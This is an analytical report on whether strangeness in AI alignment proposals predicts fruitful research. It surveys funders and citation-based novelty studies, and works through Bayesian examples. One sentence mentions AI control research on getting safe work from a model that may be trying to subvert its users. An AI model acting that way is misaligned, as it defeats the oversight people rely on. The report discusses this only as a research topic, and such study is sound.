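# Is strangeness a reliable signal of neglected but promising research directions?

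## The question, and what a funder has to decide

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend. The definition in UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* also takes in avoiding harmful side effects and keeping a system under human oversight and control. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, part of the British government.)

The field's experts disagree about which methods could work, largely because the systems that worry them most do not exist yet. A method that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones, and nobody can run the decisive test in advance. AI companies mostly rely on experiments, in which they train a model, look for bad behaviour, adjust the training and look again. Resolution, a new nonprofit under the researcher Geoffrey Irving, thinks this is unlikely to give anyone confidence before a company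 trains a superintelligent system. It wants mathematical theory alongside the experiments, and admits that all of its own bets could fail. Redwood Research, another nonprofit, helped establish "AI control", which looks for ways to get safe work out of a model even if the model is trying to subvert its users. Among the endorsements in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, one adviser favours provable guarantees because they think a solution has to hold up under optimisation pressure, while the psychologist Marcelo Mattar looks to cognitive science. OpenAI has a large research programme of its own, but Mia Glaese, a vice president of research there, also calls for "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches" in the British government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026).

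Each of these programmes is an alignment agenda, with its own account of how AI systems could be made to do what people intend. There are many agendas and no agreed test for comparing them, so some funders and researchers argue that the field should back unusual ideas, because an idea that looks strange may be one others have wrongly passed over. AE Studio, a technology company, runs an alignment team devoted to neglected approaches, and a 2026 appeal called on grantmakers to fund openly weird projects. The argument matters most to a grantmaker deciding whether to fund an unconventional proposal.

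In this report, a direction is neglected when it gets less money and labour than its prospects warrant, so a bad idea that nobody funds is not neglected. A direction is fruitful if work on it produces results that others use or settles a question, even if the answer is unwelcome. For example, a proof that some approach to alignment cannot work would be fruitful.

### Who pays for alignment research

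Most of the grant money is philanthropic, and more than half of that comes from one funder. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives away mainly the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which covers AI safety more broadly, had these estimates for the larger funders on 1 November 2026:

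| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How a proposal gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Mostly its own search; some open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | No published route |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Mostly its own search; no call open |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | By email; most get no reply |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | No unsolicited requests |
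| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Application |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Rolling application |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | No open application |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Occasional calls; none open |

Some of these figures are best guesses, and some of the money is counted twice because the funders give through one another. The $409 million for Coefficient is higher than its own figure of $351 million because Manifund adds up two of Coefficient's public grant lists. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is the least certain, since the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November. With the four smaller funders in the bulletin included, the expected total for 2026 is about $1.85 billion, and the top five rows account for roughly nine tenths of it. None of those five has a general application route in Manifund's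 listing. They find their own grantees, so a person with an odd idea and no connections can apply for only a small part of the money.

The decisions also rest with few people. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient's AI teams, says a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator, so few colleagues can correct any bias the investigator has for or against strange proposals.

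Government programmes are smaller. Britain's Alignment Project pooled £27 million from public bodies, philanthropies and companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and backed 60 projects with grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The government promised a second round for summer 2026, but UK AISI now considers a similar programme unlikely this year. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, jointly run *AI Forge*, which covers interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), control, and robustness against attack. DARPA describes the projects as high-risk and high-reward, and offers $750,000 to $3 million or more for up to a year's work.

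Companies support some outside safety research. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies, though the fund now appears to be winding down. In October 2026 NVIDIA committed computing time that it values at $250 million, over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Companies' in-house spending on safety is much harder to establish. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, worked from a rough estimate of staffing and thought this spending looked negligible compared with the money for making models more powerful.

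A research approach can be both unusual and well funded. Resolution's theory-heavy approach differs from that of the big laboratories, yet Resolution has just received the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has ever made. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a grant of $108 million plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

### A strong claim and a weak one

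The case for strange ideas comes in two strengths, and people who argue for it tend to slide from one to the other.

The strong claim is that strangeness is evidence of promise. It implies that if two proposals look equally good in every other respect, the stranger one is more likely to prove fruitful. A funder who accepts it should give strange proposals extra credit and look for more of them.

The weak claim is that strangeness should not count against a proposal. A reviewer who feels resistance to an odd idea should set that feeling aside and judge the proposal on its other features. A funder who accepts this claim corrects for a bias against odd ideas but does not favor them for being odd.

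The strong claim fails if strange proposals succeed no more often than ordinary ones of similar quality, while the weak claim fails only if they succeed less often. That is a real possibility, because a field's expectations come from what it has learned as well as from habit and fashion, and a proposal can look odd because its author doesn't know what the field has learned.

A separate argument, based on variety, depends on neither claim. If the popular agendas share an assumption, they could all fail if it is wrong, so a funder might want a few projects that do not rely on it. This can justify funding a long shot with worse odds than average, but it does not help the funder choose which one.

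### Five things people call strange

Strangeness is how far a proposal departs from what its field expects. A proposal can depart in different ways, so a reviewer who writes "this is weird" may mean any of five things.

**Unusual combinations of known ideas.** Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues hold an Alignment Project grant to apply mechanism and information design to AI. These branches of economics deal with rules, incentives and who knows what. One of the team's questions is what an AI system should remember and what its designers should make it forget. The economics and the problem are both established, but combining them is new. Researchers who measure novelty look for such pairings in a paper's references. They call a combination atypical when two earlier sources appear together less often than chance would predict.

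A research direction can be strange because it is far from the field's current methods. Most alignment researchers don't try to change the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training, but Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford do. With the usual optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Their alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards safer results.

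**Conflict with accepted results.** An invented example is a proposal for a program that can read the code of any AI system and decide correctly whether it will ever do harm. This conflicts with Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no program can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about how they behave. A reviewer should ask which of the theorem's conditions the author means to avoid. Reasonable answers include that the checker handles only a restricted class of systems, or that it sometimes returns "don't know". An author who has no answer has probably made a mistake.

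**An outsider as author.** Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help him set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Tsimerman is an outsider to alignment but not to science. An amateur with no affiliation or record is an outsider to both, so the speed of Tsimerman's grant doesn't show how an amateur would fare.

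An idea can seem strange because of how it is presented. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended the institute's mathematical research through a fictional dialogue set in a world where rocket builders have not worked out the mathematics of orbits. A reader can dislike the form and still find the argument sound. Presentation can also get a proposal rejected before anyone considers its content. Manifund notes that Coefficient's Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new safety organisations, automatically filters out submissions that appear AI-generated. That is understandable now that anyone can produce a fluent proposal in a minute, but the programme will presumably miss some good ideas from people who write badly and used a chatbot for help.

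The five kinds of strangeness often occur together. Bergemann and Morris, for example, are outsiders to alignment who also combine ideas in an unusual way, though a grant panel would find nothing odd in their manner. Keeping the kinds apart matters because we can infer little about one from evidence about another. If papers with atypical combinations turn out to do well, that doesn't make a claimed refutation of Rice's theorem more credible.

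### Two ways to be wrong

A funder can fund or decline, and the work can turn out fruitful or not.

| | Would prove fruitful | Would not prove fruitful |
|---|---|---|
| **Fund** | A success, and people see it | A failure, and people see it |
| **Decline** | A missed success, usually unseen | A sound refusal, usually unseen |

A funder that backs a failed project loses the grant, the researchers' time and whatever else the money could have bought. The size of the grant usually puts a rough limit on this loss, though a project can also do harm, for instance by making AI systems more capable without making them safer. There is no such limit on the loss from declining a project that would have succeeded, because its result could have been worth far more than the grant.

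Funding a project that fails is also more visible than refusing one that would have succeeded. Public databases list each grant with a name and an amount, and when a strange project comes to nothing, critics can point to the person who approved it. A refusal seldom leaves a public trace. If the applicant gives up, nobody learns what the work would have found. A funder's track record therefore covers only the projects it funded, unless somebody else pays for one it declined and that project succeeds. Even then, the funder has little reason to publicize its refusal.

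Some of the missed successes must be among unfunded applications like those to grantmaking.ai, a Manifund initiative that gave away $1 million in 2026. It received 581 applications, its reviewers endorsed 91, and it funded 33 projects. At least 58 proposals that a reviewer had thought worth funding got nothing from the round.

The asymmetry does not by itself show that funders should take more chances on strange work, because a declined success is just as invisible when the proposal was ordinary. Funders would have a reason to favour strange proposals if there were evidence that reviewers turn them down more readily than ordinary ones with the same prospects, for fear of a visible and embarrassing failure.

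A large potential payoff doesn't settle the matter either, because money is finite. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grant costs $200,000 and a fruitful result would be worth $5 million. The grant is better than leaving the money in the bank if its chance of success is above 4% ($200,000 divided by $5 million). But the funder has to compare it with the next proposal. If that one would return an expected $2 million for the same amount, the strange project needs a 40% chance of success to match it. Coefficient Giving expects to go on "saying no to many proposals, even good ones" for this sort of reason. So declining a project that later succeeds may not be a mistake if the money went to something with better prospects at the time.

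A funder also has to consider how soon an idea will be useful. Some scientific ideas went unrecognized for decades before becoming important, but Resolution thinks superintelligence may arrive within a few years. For a funder who agrees, an alignment idea that only becomes useful in 2050 is in practice a failure.

### How science judges research, and what citations can show

Most of the evidence on whether strange work succeeds comes from ordinary science and depends on the ways scientists judge one another.

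A grant panel has a harder job than a journal's peer reviewers, because it judges work that nobody has done yet. For the Alignment Project, for example, UK AISI received more than 800 applications and assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. It shortlisted 101 applicants, who worked with its staff on their plans and budgets, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. Under criteria like these, an unusual proposal can gain on innovation and lose as much on feasibility, because reviewers find it harder to believe in a method they have never seen work.

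To find out afterwards who was right, researchers mostly count citations, the number of later papers that list a given paper among their references. Because fields differ in size and citation habits, careful studies compare a paper only with others from its own field and year. A hit paper is one of the most cited in that group, usually in the top 1% or 5%. Citations are useful because they exist for millions of papers, they don't depend on a single judge's taste, and many other researchers have at least noticed a heavily cited paper.

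Citation counts are an imperfect stand-in for value. An author may cite a paper to attack it, out of courtesy, or because everyone else does. A count taken after three years misses work that people take up after twenty. Papers on crowded topics have more potential citers, so even an excellent result in a neglected direction may collect few citations at first. And if funders decline a proposal and the work never goes ahead, there are no papers to count.

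Alignment adds difficulties of its own, because much of the work appears as forum posts and a company may adopt a safety technique without publishing anything about it. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* tries to compare AI companies by their published safety research, but calls the connection between its accurate measurement and the thing of interest dubious. Citation counts have the same problem, because a grantmaker wants to know whether a piece of research made dangerous systems less likely, and a citation count records only that other authors mentioned it.

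## Measuring novelty, and what it predicts about impact

Citation counts roughly measure a paper's success. To test whether strange papers do better, researchers also need a measure of strangeness that they can apply to millions of papers without reading them. They usually start with each paper's reference list. If new ideas mostly recombine old ones, a paper whose sources are rarely cited together has probably combined ideas that people usually keep apart.

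That reasoning covers unusual combinations of known ideas, but not the other kinds of strangeness.

### How a reference list becomes a score

In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi et al. (2013) introduced the best-known novelty score and applied it to 17.9 million papers in the Web of Science, a database of journal articles and their references. They used each journal to represent an area of knowledge and calculated the score as follows.

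1. Take one paper and list every possible pair of its references. Ten references make 45 pairs.
2. Write down the two journals in each pair.
3. Do this for every paper from the same year, and count how often each pair of journals turns up.
4. Work out how often each pair would turn up by chance.
5. Compare the two counts.

The fourth step takes most of the work. A computer picks two citations at random and swaps their targets, so that each paper now cites what the other one cited. It only swaps citations that start in the same year and end in the same year. After enough swaps, every paper still has as many references as before and still collects as many citations at the same times, but who cites whom is random. Uzzi et al. made ten of these scrambled databases and counted the journal pairs in each. The average over the ten is the expected count, and the standard deviation describes how much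 the count varies by luck. The score for a pair is then

$$z = \frac{\text{observed count} - \text{expected count}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

A positive z-score means that the two journals appear together more often than chance predicts. A negative one marks an atypical combination.

*How Atypical Combinations of Scientific Ideas Are Related to Impact* (Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a 1995 paper on tropical cyclones that cites articles in *Nature* and the *Journal of Climate*. Papers from that year paired these two journals 2,720 times, against 1,392 expected by chance. The standard deviation works out to about 28, so z is 1,328 divided by 28, or about 47. *Nature* and *Monthly Weather Review* were paired a similar number of times, 2,226, but 3,779 pairings were expected by chance, so z is about −25.

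A paper therefore has many z-scores, which Uzzi et al. summarize with two numbers. The median describes the bulk of the paper's pairings, and the 10th percentile describes its unusual ones. Uzzi et al. call a paper conventional if its median is in the upper half of all papers, and novel if its 10th percentile is below zero.

Suppose a machine learning paper has five references, four to different machine learning journals and one to an economics journal, which makes ten pairs. The six pairs within machine learning score 130, 150, 180, 220, 260 and 300, and the four mixed pairs score −12, −4, 5 and 20. The median of all ten scores is 140. Half of all papers in the 1990s had a median above 99.5, so this paper is conventional. Its 10th percentile is at or near the lowest score, −12, so it is also novel.

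Now suppose the author replaces one of the machine learning references with a second economics paper. With three references from one field and two from the other, six of the ten pairs are mixed. Suppose they score −12, −9, −4, 5, 14 and 20. The fifth and sixth of the ten values are now 14 and 20, so the median drops to 17, and the paper is novel but no longer conventional. To count as both, a paper needs one dominant field and a few references from elsewhere, so a paper that draws evenly on two fields will usually fail.

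Both labels are broad. About 41% of papers in the 1990s counted as "novel" because their 10th percentile was below zero. A paper outside the conventional half isn't necessarily very unusual, since fewer than 3% of papers had a median below zero.

### Mostly ordinary, with a few odd pairings

Uzzi et al. defined a hit as a paper in the top 5% by citations over its first eight years. Five papers in a hundred are hits by definition, and the question is how they spread over the four possible combinations. For papers from 1990 to 2000 they found these rates:

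| Hits per 100 papers | Novel | Not novel |
|---|---|---|
| **Conventional** | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| **Not conventional** | 5.33 | 2.05 |

The best group had a hit rate nearly twice the average and made up 6.7% of all papers. Its papers are mostly highly conventional but include a few rare pairings. The hit rate kept rising with conventionality until somewhere between the 85th and 95th percentile.

Papers that were novel without being conventional had 5.33 hits per hundred, which is about average and slightly below the rate for papers with nothing unusual in them. This gives funders little reason to treat strangeness alone as a sign of a future hit.

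Novelty does carry information about impact, but it is no substitute for conventionality. Among the unconventional papers in the table, those with a few atypical pairings had a hit rate of 5.33 per hundred, compared with 2.05 for those without. The two associations are almost exactly additive. Novelty is associated with about 3.3 more hits per hundred papers whether or not the papers are conventional, and conventionality with about 3.8 more whether or not they are novel.

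Uzzi et al. suggest that the familiar part matters so much because it helps to be where other scientists are already looking. They also point out that authors sometimes present new ideas in familiar forms. Newton presented his laws of gravitation in accepted geometry, although he had relied on his new calculus to find them, and Darwin opened the *Origin of Species* with the breeding of dogs, cattle and birds. On this account, conventional references make a new idea easier to absorb. They may instead show that the author knows the field and has avoided its known mistakes. The citation data can't separate these explanations, but a grantmaker would want to know which is right, because poor presentation is easier to fix than gaps in an author's knowledge.

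Papers with one author were the least likely to pass the test for novelty: 36% did, compared with half of those with three or more authors.

Uzzi et al. overstated how general the pattern is when they called it nearly universal. Their headline rates use one citation threshold for all of science, so differences between fields could produce part of the pattern. When the same team set the threshold separately within each of 243 subfields, papers that were both conventional and novel had the highest rate of highly cited work in 64% of them. In another 20%, papers that were novel but not conventional had the highest rate. Mukherjee and colleagues also report that the mixture does not lead to high-impact work in geography.

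The scrambling is a more serious problem. Bradley, Devarakonda and colleagues (2019) point out in *Co-citations in context* that it lets a physics reference be swapped with one from entomology or classical literature. Real authors seldom cite so widely, so nearly any combination of references within a discipline looks conventional by comparison. When Bradley and colleagues scrambled the references of applied physics papers against the whole Web of Science, the number of references to genetics went from 1 to 1,496.

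They redid the analysis for three fields and allowed swaps only within each field, which matched real citation habits much better. The general pattern did not hold. In immunology and metabolism, highly cited papers tended to be conventional, and novelty made little difference. In applied physics the reverse was true. The ranking of the four groups also changed with the cut-offs for "hit" and "novel". Three fields is a small sample, but it shows that the 9.11 is an average over fields that behave differently. No one has calculated the figure for AI alignment.

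Bradley and colleagues also cite a 2014 replication by Boyack and Klavans, who found that three multidisciplinary journals accounted for 9.4% of all atypical combinations. In the cyclone paper, for example, the most atypical pair listed is *Monthly Weather Review* and *Nature*, though it isn't unusual for a meteorologist to cite *Nature*. Papers in every science cite *Nature*, so chance alone would pair it with the weather journal more often than they are actually cited together.

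### Pairings that nobody had made before

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) use a stricter test in *Bias against Novelty in Science*. They check whether a paper cites two journals that no earlier paper, going back to 1980, had cited together. They then weight each new pair by how hard it was to make, treating a pair as harder if papers less often cite the two journals alongside the same third journals.

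Their own miniature example can be worked by hand. Journals A and B have never met. In the last three years, papers have cited A with journal C three times and with journal E five times. They have cited B with C six times, with D twice and with E three times. To compare the two patterns, multiply the matching entries and add them up: 3×6 + 0×2 + 5×3 = 33. Divide by the lengths of the two rows of numbers, √34 and √49, whose product is about 40.8. The result, 0.81, is the cosine similarity, which would be 1 for identical patterns and 0 for journals with no company in common. The difficulty is 1 minus this, or 0.19, so pairing A with B was easy. A paper's novelty is the sum of the difficulties of all its new pairs:

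$$\text{Novelty} = \sum_{\text{new pairs}} (1 - \text{cosine similarity})$$

One of their illustrations is a 2004 paper by Denk and Horstmann, who put a slicing machine inside an electron microscope so that it could photograph brain tissue layer by layer. The paper cites 19 journals, which make 171 pairs, and nine of those were new. Their total of 5.79 puts the paper in the top 1% of its field. It is a good example because the method was a new combination of existing machines and later helped people map the brain. But all nine new pairs involve a single journal, *Nature Materials*, which had only started in 2002, so some of the measured novelty may just reflect the journal's age. The total also depends on details of the formula. In an earlier version of the study, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) gave the same nine pairs a total of 8.99.

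The main analysis covers 661,643 articles from 2001. An article counts once in each field it belongs to, which gives 1.04 million observations (1.06 million in the 2016 version). Most observations (89%) have no new pair. Wang and colleagues call a paper highly novel if its score is in the top 1% of its field, and moderately novel if it has at least one new pair but scores lower. The typical moderately novel paper has one new pair, and the typical highly novel paper has seven.

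The study followed citations for 15 years and compared papers with the same field, numbers of references and authors, and international make-up. It defined a hit as a paper in the top 1%.

| Compared with papers that have no new pair | Moderately novel | Highly novel |
|---|---|---|
| Average citations | 3% more | 16% more |
| Spread of citations | no difference | 18% wider |
| Odds of a hit | 13% higher | 57% higher |
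| Odds of landing in the bottom 10% instead of the middle 80% | 5% lower | 15% higher |
| Odds of a hit, counting only citations from the paper's own field | about 10% lower | no difference |
| Odds of a hit, counting only citations from other fields | 37% higher | 95% higher |

Highly novel papers included more big successes and more papers that hardly anyone cited, but they did better on average. In the patent research that *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reviews, unusual combinations also had a wider spread of citations, but their average was lower.

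If 1% of ordinary papers are hits, a 57% higher rate means that about 1.6% of highly novel papers are hits and about 98% are not.

Moderate novelty seems to differ from high novelty in kind, not just in degree. Compared with ordinary papers, moderately novel ones showed a small gain in impact and no extra risk of being among the lowest-impact papers, though they did worse in their home fields.

The last two rows matter most to someone who funds a single field. The whole advantage of novel papers came from readers in other fields, and 19% more fields cited a highly novel paper than an ordinary one with as many citations. If an alignment researcher borrows from biology and publishes in the usual places, alignment is the home field, and this evidence gives no reason to expect extra impact there. The evidence is much more favourable when a mathematician publishes a result in a mathematics journal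 and alignment researchers pick it up, because they are then the readers from another field.

The advantage takes years to appear, so a study with a short citation window would have missed it. Wang and colleagues counted a new pair only if another paper used it again within three years. They did this to remove trivial pairings, but it also makes the definition depend a little on hindsight, since a combination that no other paper reused in that time doesn't count as novel. They report that the results hold without this condition. Several of the findings did not hold in the social sciences and humanities, perhaps because the database covers those fields poorly.

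### Surprise, and scientists far from home

The journals a paper cites show where its sources come from, but not what the paper is about. In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, Shi and Evans (2023) measure the two separately, using a paper's subject keywords for its contents and the journals it cites for its contexts. Their data include nearly 20 million biomedical papers, half a million physics papers and 6.5 million American patents.

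Instead of comparing a paper with a random shuffle, they built a model that predicts which combinations will appear next year, and they call a paper surprising if the model gave its combination a low probability. The model places every keyword in an abstract space whose dimensions correspond roughly to scientific fields. How strongly it expects a combination *h* is

$$\lambda_h = \sum_d \prod_{i \in h} \theta_{id} \times \prod_{i \in h} r_i$$

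where θ is the probability that keyword *i* belongs to dimension *d*, and *r* is the keyword's popularity. Take an invented case with two dimensions and three equally popular keywords. The first belongs to the two dimensions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the second with 0.8 and 0.2, and the third with 0.1 and 0.9. The first two together score 0.9×0.8 + 0.1×0.2 = 0.74. The first and third score 0.9×0.1 + 0.1×0.9 = 0.18, so the model expects that pairing about a quarter as often. Unlike the older scores, this one treats all of a paper's keywords at once and doesn't break them into pairs. It is also good at its job. Given a real combination of keywords from the following year and a random one, it picked the real one more than 95% of the time.

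Biomedical papers with the most surprising keywords were twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, meaning in the top 10%. Those with the most surprising cited journals were four times as likely, and those at the extreme on both were about five times as likely, so nearly half of them were hits.

These effects are much larger than the earlier ones, partly because Shi and Evans look at the far end of the scale, while Uzzi's scheme counts four papers in ten as "novel". But the findings also conflict, since papers in the 2013 data did best with a conventional core, while those in the 2023 data did better the more improbable their set of cited journals. The two studies use different models, fields and thresholds for a hit, and it is hard to say which of these differences explains the conflict.

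Novelty of content and novelty of context were almost unrelated, so a paper can be strange in one and ordinary in the other. Altschul and colleagues' paper on software for searching protein and DNA databases, one of the most cited ever, was in the 97th percentile for how surprising its sources were, but only the 15th for its subject. Nobel-winning papers in medicine had surprising contents but less surprising sources than the average paper. Shi and Evans attribute this to conservative award committees, which belong to disciplines and undervalue work that crosses their borders. It could equally be that some of the deepest discoveries come from people who find something unexpected within their own field.

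Shi and Evans also compared three sources of surprising work: scientists with varied careers, teams with varied members, and what they call expeditions. In an expedition, authors publish far from their previous fields, as when a physicist publishes in a cell biology journal. Expeditions were the strongest predictor of the three, and papers from the most distant ones were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. The effect disappeared for patents. They think this is because inventors cross boundaries so routinely that doing so no longer distinguishes anyone.

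This is the best evidence there is for backing outsiders, but it covers only working scientists who moved into a new field. Shi and Evans compute the length of an expedition from the author's earlier publications, so the sample excludes amateurs with no record. Everyone in it had also persuaded an editor and reviewers in the new field. Jacob Tsimerman, the Fields medallist whom Coefficient Giving is funding, fits this description. Shi and Evans don't claim that distance causes success, and they call for experiments to test whether it does.

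### Other ways to measure success, and newer scores

A heavily cited paper may open a new line of work or consolidate an existing one. Lin, Evans and Wu (2022), in *New directions in science emerge from disconnection and discord*, distinguish the two with a measure called disruption. They check whether later papers that cite a given paper also cite its sources. For example, if 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both the paper and its sources, and 20 cite only the sources, its disruption is (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.4. The scale runs from −1 to 1.

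Atypical papers were nearly twice as likely as conventional ones to score above zero on disruption. The thoroughly strange papers, those with a negative median z-score, did best. Disruption is the only measure in this group on which they beat Uzzi's mostly familiar papers, so whether a funder should favor strangeness depends partly on which outcome it wants. But it would be a mistake to treat disruption as the better goal. The first laboratory observation of Bose-Einstein condensation, a state of matter that physicists had predicted 70 years earlier, scores −0.58, yet it was fruitful by the definition used here because it settled a question.

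Lin and colleagues also rebuilt the Uzzi score as a distance between journals. They took a type of neural network that learns word meanings and trained it on journals instead, so that journals cited together end up close to each other. These distances change from year to year, so a strangeness score applies only to a particular year. Mark Granovetter's 1973 paper on social networks cited both mathematical biology and sociology. That combination was much rarer then, and it has become more common partly because the paper was so successful.

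The newest work mostly refines these tools. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) uses a model like Shi and Evans's and keeps their split between contents and sources, on the grounds that a combination may be surprising either because people have tried it many times and failed or because nobody in the discipline was in a position to think of it. The 2013 score is also still in everyday use. *Scientific tools and Innovation* (2026) takes it from a public dataset and counts any paper that scores below zero as novel.

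Measures built on words or concepts also have a blind spot. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* tracks only concepts that occur at least nine times, and warns that such methods favour topics the literature already mentions repeatedly. A program that looks for unusual pairs of known terms won't find an idea so new that it has no settled name, so these measures seem poorly suited to detecting neglected ideas.

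### Do the scores agree with experts?

All of this assumes that the scores measure novelty. Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019) tested that assumption in *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* using F1000Prime, a service in which senior biomedical researchers recommend papers and attach tags such as "new finding" or "confirmation". They compared the tags on 23,206 papers with a revised version of the Uzzi score and with the Wang score.

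The Uzzi score did fairly well. A rise of one standard deviation came with 59% more "novel drug target" tags, 29% more "technical advance" tags and 7% more "new finding" tags, and with 13% fewer "confirmation" tags. The Wang score mostly failed, as papers that scored higher on it had slightly fewer "new finding" and "novel drug target" tags.

Even the better score would be nearly useless to a grantmaker judging a single paper, although its relationship with the tags is clear across 23,000 papers. The statistical model accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in the "new finding" tag and under 3% for "novel drug target", the tag it explained best.

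Experts give the tag "controversial" to papers that challenge established dogma. In this sample, the tag became 10% less common as the Uzzi score rose, so drawing on unusual sources is evidently not the same as disputing accepted results. But Shi and Evans found that papers with surprising sources were more likely to receive the same tag on the same service, so the question isn't settled.

Fontana, Iori and colleagues (2020) are more critical of both scores in *New and atypical combinations*. They studied 230,854 physics articles and checked the scores against a scrambled citation network, standard measures of interdisciplinarity, and lists of papers that had led to Nobel Prizes or that physicists regard as milestones. The Uzzi score overlapped heavily with interdisciplinarity. The Wang score mostly followed the structure of the citation network and distinguished poorly between novel articles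 and others. The two scores picked out different articles, and both missed some of the prizewinning and milestone papers.

Fontana and colleagues think the problem is the method itself. A reference list shows what an author combined but not how, so two papers can have identical references even if one is routine and the other is a breakthrough. The discovery of giant magnetoresistance, which won the 2007 Nobel Prize in physics, came from work within one discipline, so a score based on distance between disciplines would detect little novelty in it.

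The favourable and unfavourable assessments of the Uzzi score may both be right. If biomedical experts tend to see work that crosses disciplines as novel, a measure of interdisciplinarity will agree with their tags. In that case, much of the evidence so far concerns interdisciplinary research, and funders should be cautious about applying it to ideas that are strange for other reasons.

An applicant could also raise either score by adding a stray reference or two. Past authors had no reason to do this, but applicants would if funders started using the scores. The scores would hardly work for alignment proposals anyway. The Web of Science method ignores references outside its database, which excluded 12 of the cyclone paper's 22. An alignment proposal that cites mostly forum posts and preprints would lose far more.

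### The papers that are missing

Every study described here covers only published papers or granted patents. They leave out rejected manuscripts, unfunded projects, and theories that cranks post on their own websites. The Bornmann study covers only papers that an expert recommended.

Studying only published papers could reverse the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that journals receive 1,000 ordinary manuscripts, of which 100 are good, and 1,000 strange ones, of which 50 are good. Reviewers are lenient with the ordinary manuscripts and accept 500, including all the good ones. They are suspicious of the strange ones and accept only 100, of which 40 are good. Among the published papers, 40% of the strange ones are good, against 20% of the ordinary ones, so a researcher may conclude that strangeness doubles the chance of success. But among all the submitted manuscripts, the strange ones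 were half as likely to be good (5% against 10%).

Shi and Evans expect that the impact they found depends on the collective scepticism that novel work has to overcome in peer review. If they are right, the higher impact is limited to strange work that passed sceptical review, and it would shrink or vanish for a funder who dropped that review to be more welcoming.

The bias could also run the other way. If reviewers reject the boldest good papers and accept the tamer ones, strangeness looks less valuable in the published record than it is. We can't tell from citation data alone which effect is larger, because we would also need the rejected work and some way of knowing how it would have turned out. A grantmaker reads proposals before any journal has filtered them, and a strange one may come from researchers like Denk and Horstmann or from someone who has never studied the subject.

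## How much strangeness should change the odds

A grantmaker can use Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that a strange proposal will prove fruitful. One input is the base rate, which is the share of all proposals, strange or not, that prove fruitful. The other is the likelihood ratio, which is the share of fruitful proposals that are strange divided by the share of unfruitful proposals that are strange.

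The rule is simplest with odds in place of percentages. A 5% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 19, since 19 such proposals fail for every one that succeeds. To take a sign into account, multiply the odds by its likelihood ratio:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{share of fruitful proposals with the sign}}{\text{share of unfruitful proposals with the sign}}$$

### A thousand proposals

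All the numbers in this example are invented. A funder receives 1,000 proposals, of which 50 would prove fruitful. Reviewers find 30% of the fruitful ones strange and 20% of the rest.

| | Fruitful | Not fruitful | Chance of being fruitful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strange** | 15 | 190 | 7.3% |
| **Not strange** | 35 | 760 | 4.4% |
| **All** | 50 | 950 | 5% |

The likelihood ratio is 30% divided by 20%, or 1.5. This raises the odds that a proposal is fruitful from 1:19 to 1.5:19, which is the 7.3% probability in the table. So strangeness is a sign of promise here, but about 93 in 100 strange proposals still fail. A funder who backed only strange proposals would also miss 35 of the 50 fruitful ones.

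Strangeness can't be strong evidence that a proposal will be fruitful when it is also common among unfruitful ones. Even if all 50 fruitful proposals looked strange, the ratio would rise only to 5, and a strange proposal would have about a 21% chance of being fruitful, because 190 unfruitful proposals look strange too.

Now suppose a reviewer works through the central argument of each proposal, and 60% of the fruitful proposals pass this test of content, compared with 10% of the others. Then 9 of the 15 strange and fruitful proposals pass, as do 19 of the 190 strange and unfruitful ones. A strange proposal that passes therefore has a 9 in 28 chance of being fruitful, or about 32%. Equivalently, the test has a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises the odds that a strange proposal is fruitful from 1.5:19 to 9:19.

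Most of that rise comes from the test. An ordinary proposal that passes has a chance of about 22%.

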